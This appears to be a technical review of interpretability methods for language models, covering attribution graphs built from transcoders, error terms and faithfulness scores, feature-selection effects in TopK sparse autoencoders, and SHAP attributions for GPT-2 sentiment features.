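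*ADAG* groups neurons that respond to the same words and promote the same outputs, to make neuron circuits easier to read. A language model then writes several descriptions of each group, and the program keeps the one that best helps another model predict the group's scores. On questions about state capitals, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.77 for the words that activate a group, about the same as with human descriptions. For the outputs that a group promotes, the correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.65 for human descriptions. The program had an advantage in these comparisons because it chose its descriptions by the same measure.

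### Error terms and replacement models

Neurons have one clear advantage over learned features in that together they make up the model's actual computation. An SAE leaves an error term, the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct, because it has a limited number of features and may use only a few of them at once. Allowing error terms as nodes helped the SAEs in the Llama comparison because each error node contains everything the SAE missed at that point, but nobody can interpret these nodes.

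Ameisen and colleagues use a transcoder, a network related to an SAE. It predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it receives. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. About 235 features were active per token, and the normalised error was 21.7%.

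Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the original predicted the correct token on them but with less than 80% confidence.

To explain a particular prompt, the researchers make the replacement match the original exactly by adding the error at every layer and token as a fixed value. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. This produces an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Its edges are scores for how much each node contributes to later ones. Within the replacement model, the scores obey the sum rule exactly. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) proves the same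 for an image generator's graphs before any pruning, excluding a constant.

The scores in a graph can add up exactly to the output even when the graph describes the original model incorrectly. Suppose an MLP computes x², and the input is 2. The transcoder computes 1.5x, which gives 3, so the error term is 1. The graph gives x a score of 3 and the error a score of 1, which add up to the correct output of 4. But if x falls to 1, the original output falls to 1, while the replacement, with the error term held at 1, gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. A transcoder that computed 2x would have no error at x = 2 but would still be wrong at x = 1.

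Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of this in a graph for a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, features for the city and the country strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder skipped this process and computed the city features at the start. Its graph was shorter and easier to read, but it misrepresents the model if the model does strengthen the features step by step.

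An attribution graph that treats attention patterns as fixed can leave out the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked which year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because the model selected that option through the attention patterns that the graph doesn't explain.

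### How much the graphs captured

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt.

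For one representative prompt, the cross-layer graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Replacement scores are lower than completeness scores because errors compound with each step in a path. If each node gets 80% of its input from features and tokens, a path with two steps keeps 64% of the influence and a path with four steps keeps 41%. Cross-layer graphs lose less influence because their paths are shorter. In another of the paper's examples, their paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer graphs.

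Even these graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune the nodes with the least influence on the output. The table shows the result for an acronym-completion prompt. Pruned nodes count as errors in the completeness score.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises the score by 0.12, while the next 82 nodes add only 0.13. A short explanation therefore leaves out a large part of the computation. The diagrams in the published case studies are simpler still, because the researchers group related features by hand.

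Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that by their own judgement the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One failure involved a request, in scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

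### Checking graphs against the original model

Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well as reasoning in two steps.

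Arora and colleagues found similar groups in Llama using only neurons. Their circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the categories in Claude, and changing the activations of five of the groups changed Llama's answer in the expected way. Finding similar steps in a different model with different units makes it less likely that the steps are an artifact of the transcoder, although the researchers knew which groups to look for.

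To test how reliable graphs are beyond individual case studies, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features in the original model. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the measured effect. The comparison ignored signs, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly predicted which features would strengthen and which would weaken.

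They also made the same changes to the replacement and original models and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Even with the best possible rescaling, a similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of the squared change unexplained. The errors grew over further layers, especially in the size of the change, and larger transcoders did slightly worse. Graphs are therefore more reliable about nearby steps than about long chains of steps.

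In some stricter tests on the image generator, Mazur and colleagues altered features during image generation, and annotators compared the resulting images with unaltered ones without knowing which were which. Altering features chosen from a graph was better at overriding the generator's usual colour for an object than altering the colour feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than altering features chosen because they were active at the same time.

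### Features just below the cutoff

Attribution graphs usually include only features that were active on the original prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, November 2026) showed that leaving out the other features can make the graphs' predictions badly wrong. The paper studies TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which calculate a raw value for every feature, keep the k largest positive values as activations and set the rest to zero. In the main example, the SAE keeps 16 of its 32,768 features for each token.

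Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and ablating a feature in the previous layer lowers the raw value of feature 2 by 0.2.

| Feature | Raw value before | Raw value after | Activation before | Activation after | Graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |

Feature 2 falls below feature 3, so the SAE drops it and selects feature 3 instead. A standard graph correctly predicts the small change in the raw value, but it holds the selection fixed, so it misses both jumps in the activations.

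In five pairs of public SAEs from neighbouring layers of small language models, ablating one feature changed the selection of features in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in activations.

Li's remedy is to apply the predicted changes to every raw value and then select the top k again. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted change from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. The method did worse than the standard graph when Li ablated all 16 active features at once, with an error of 0.670 compared with 0.631. Running the model again was also faster than using the method for the number of ablations in the main tests.

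The problem depends on how the SAE selects features. In an SAE that keeps every positive value, a feature's activation rises gradually from zero instead of jumping, and the standard graph's median error was only 0.075. The transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use turn each feature on at its own threshold, so their activations can also jump, but Li didn't test these transcoders.

Better predictions of the SAE's features didn't lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured the change in its preference between verb forms. The new method's average error was 0.285, worse than both the standard graph's 0.146 and the 0.237 from predicting no change.

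The error term explains this result. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstructed activation jumps, but the model's real activation changes much less, so the error term jumps in the opposite direction to make up the difference. Li's test kept the old error term, so nothing cancelled the jump. Many of the swaps therefore reflect changes in how the SAE describes the model more than changes in the model itself. A graph can be more faithful to the SAE but less faithful to the model, at least on this task and pair of SAEs.

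The cutoff also affects comparisons between SAEs. Li trained several SAEs on the same model with different random seeds and expressed one SAE's features as combinations of another's. This recovered 85% of the first SAE's graph, but only 47% when the combinations were limited to features that passed the second SAE's cutoff. Adding back the 10% of excluded features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. Two graphs of the same model can therefore look very different because similar features fell on opposite sides of the cutoff.

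### SHAP scores for SAE features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) tests scores for individual SAE features instead of whole circuits or graphs. It uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and an SAE with 32,768 features on its seventh layer. The task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

The researchers trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from the SAE features. One was linear and the other was a neural network that used 116 of the features. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction. To measure a feature's real effect, they changed its activation inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

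For the neural network probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and none predicted the direction of the effects. The paper concludes that agreement between methods is not evidence that their scores are faithful. All three methods measured features against the same 100 reviews, which may have made them agree for reasons unrelated to GPT-2.

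The failure to predict direction has a simpler explanation in the case of the linear probe. The researchers averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 reviews, which gives

average φⱼ = wⱼ · (average of xⱼ in the 2,000 reviews − average of xⱼ in the 100 baseline reviews)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight for feature j. Both groups are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is close to zero and its sign is mostly chance. Averaging therefore destroyed the information about direction. The probe's own weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

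Scores for individual reviews avoid the problem too, but they predicted direction only slightly better than chance. Among features active in a review, the scores' correlation with the signed effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. Some of this weakness could come from the probes, because a score can describe a probe perfectly and still mispredict what GPT-2 does with the same feature.

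The researchers also made edits whose effect on sentiment they knew in advance. They deleted the only emotional word from 100 reviews and added a short clause, such as "it was wonderful", to 100 others. They checked whether the features whose activations the edit had changed received high scores. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen other feature, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

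GPT-2's preference moved in the right direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so the deletions did affect the model. The paper suggests that deleting a word changes many features by amounts too small to detect. The design may also have favoured insertions, because the researchers read the SAE features at the end of the review, where they added the new clause, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere. A deletion also tends to turn features off, and a feature that is off usually gets a score close to zero.

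These results come from one small model, one SAE, one layer and one task, so they don't show that attribution fails inside language models generally. Attribution scores did much better in the Llama study, but the test was easier. That study attributed the model's own output instead of a probe's, compared each sentence with a close match, and tested whether the scores identified a group of neurons that worked together. A method can pass that test without correctly predicting the effect of each neuron in the group.
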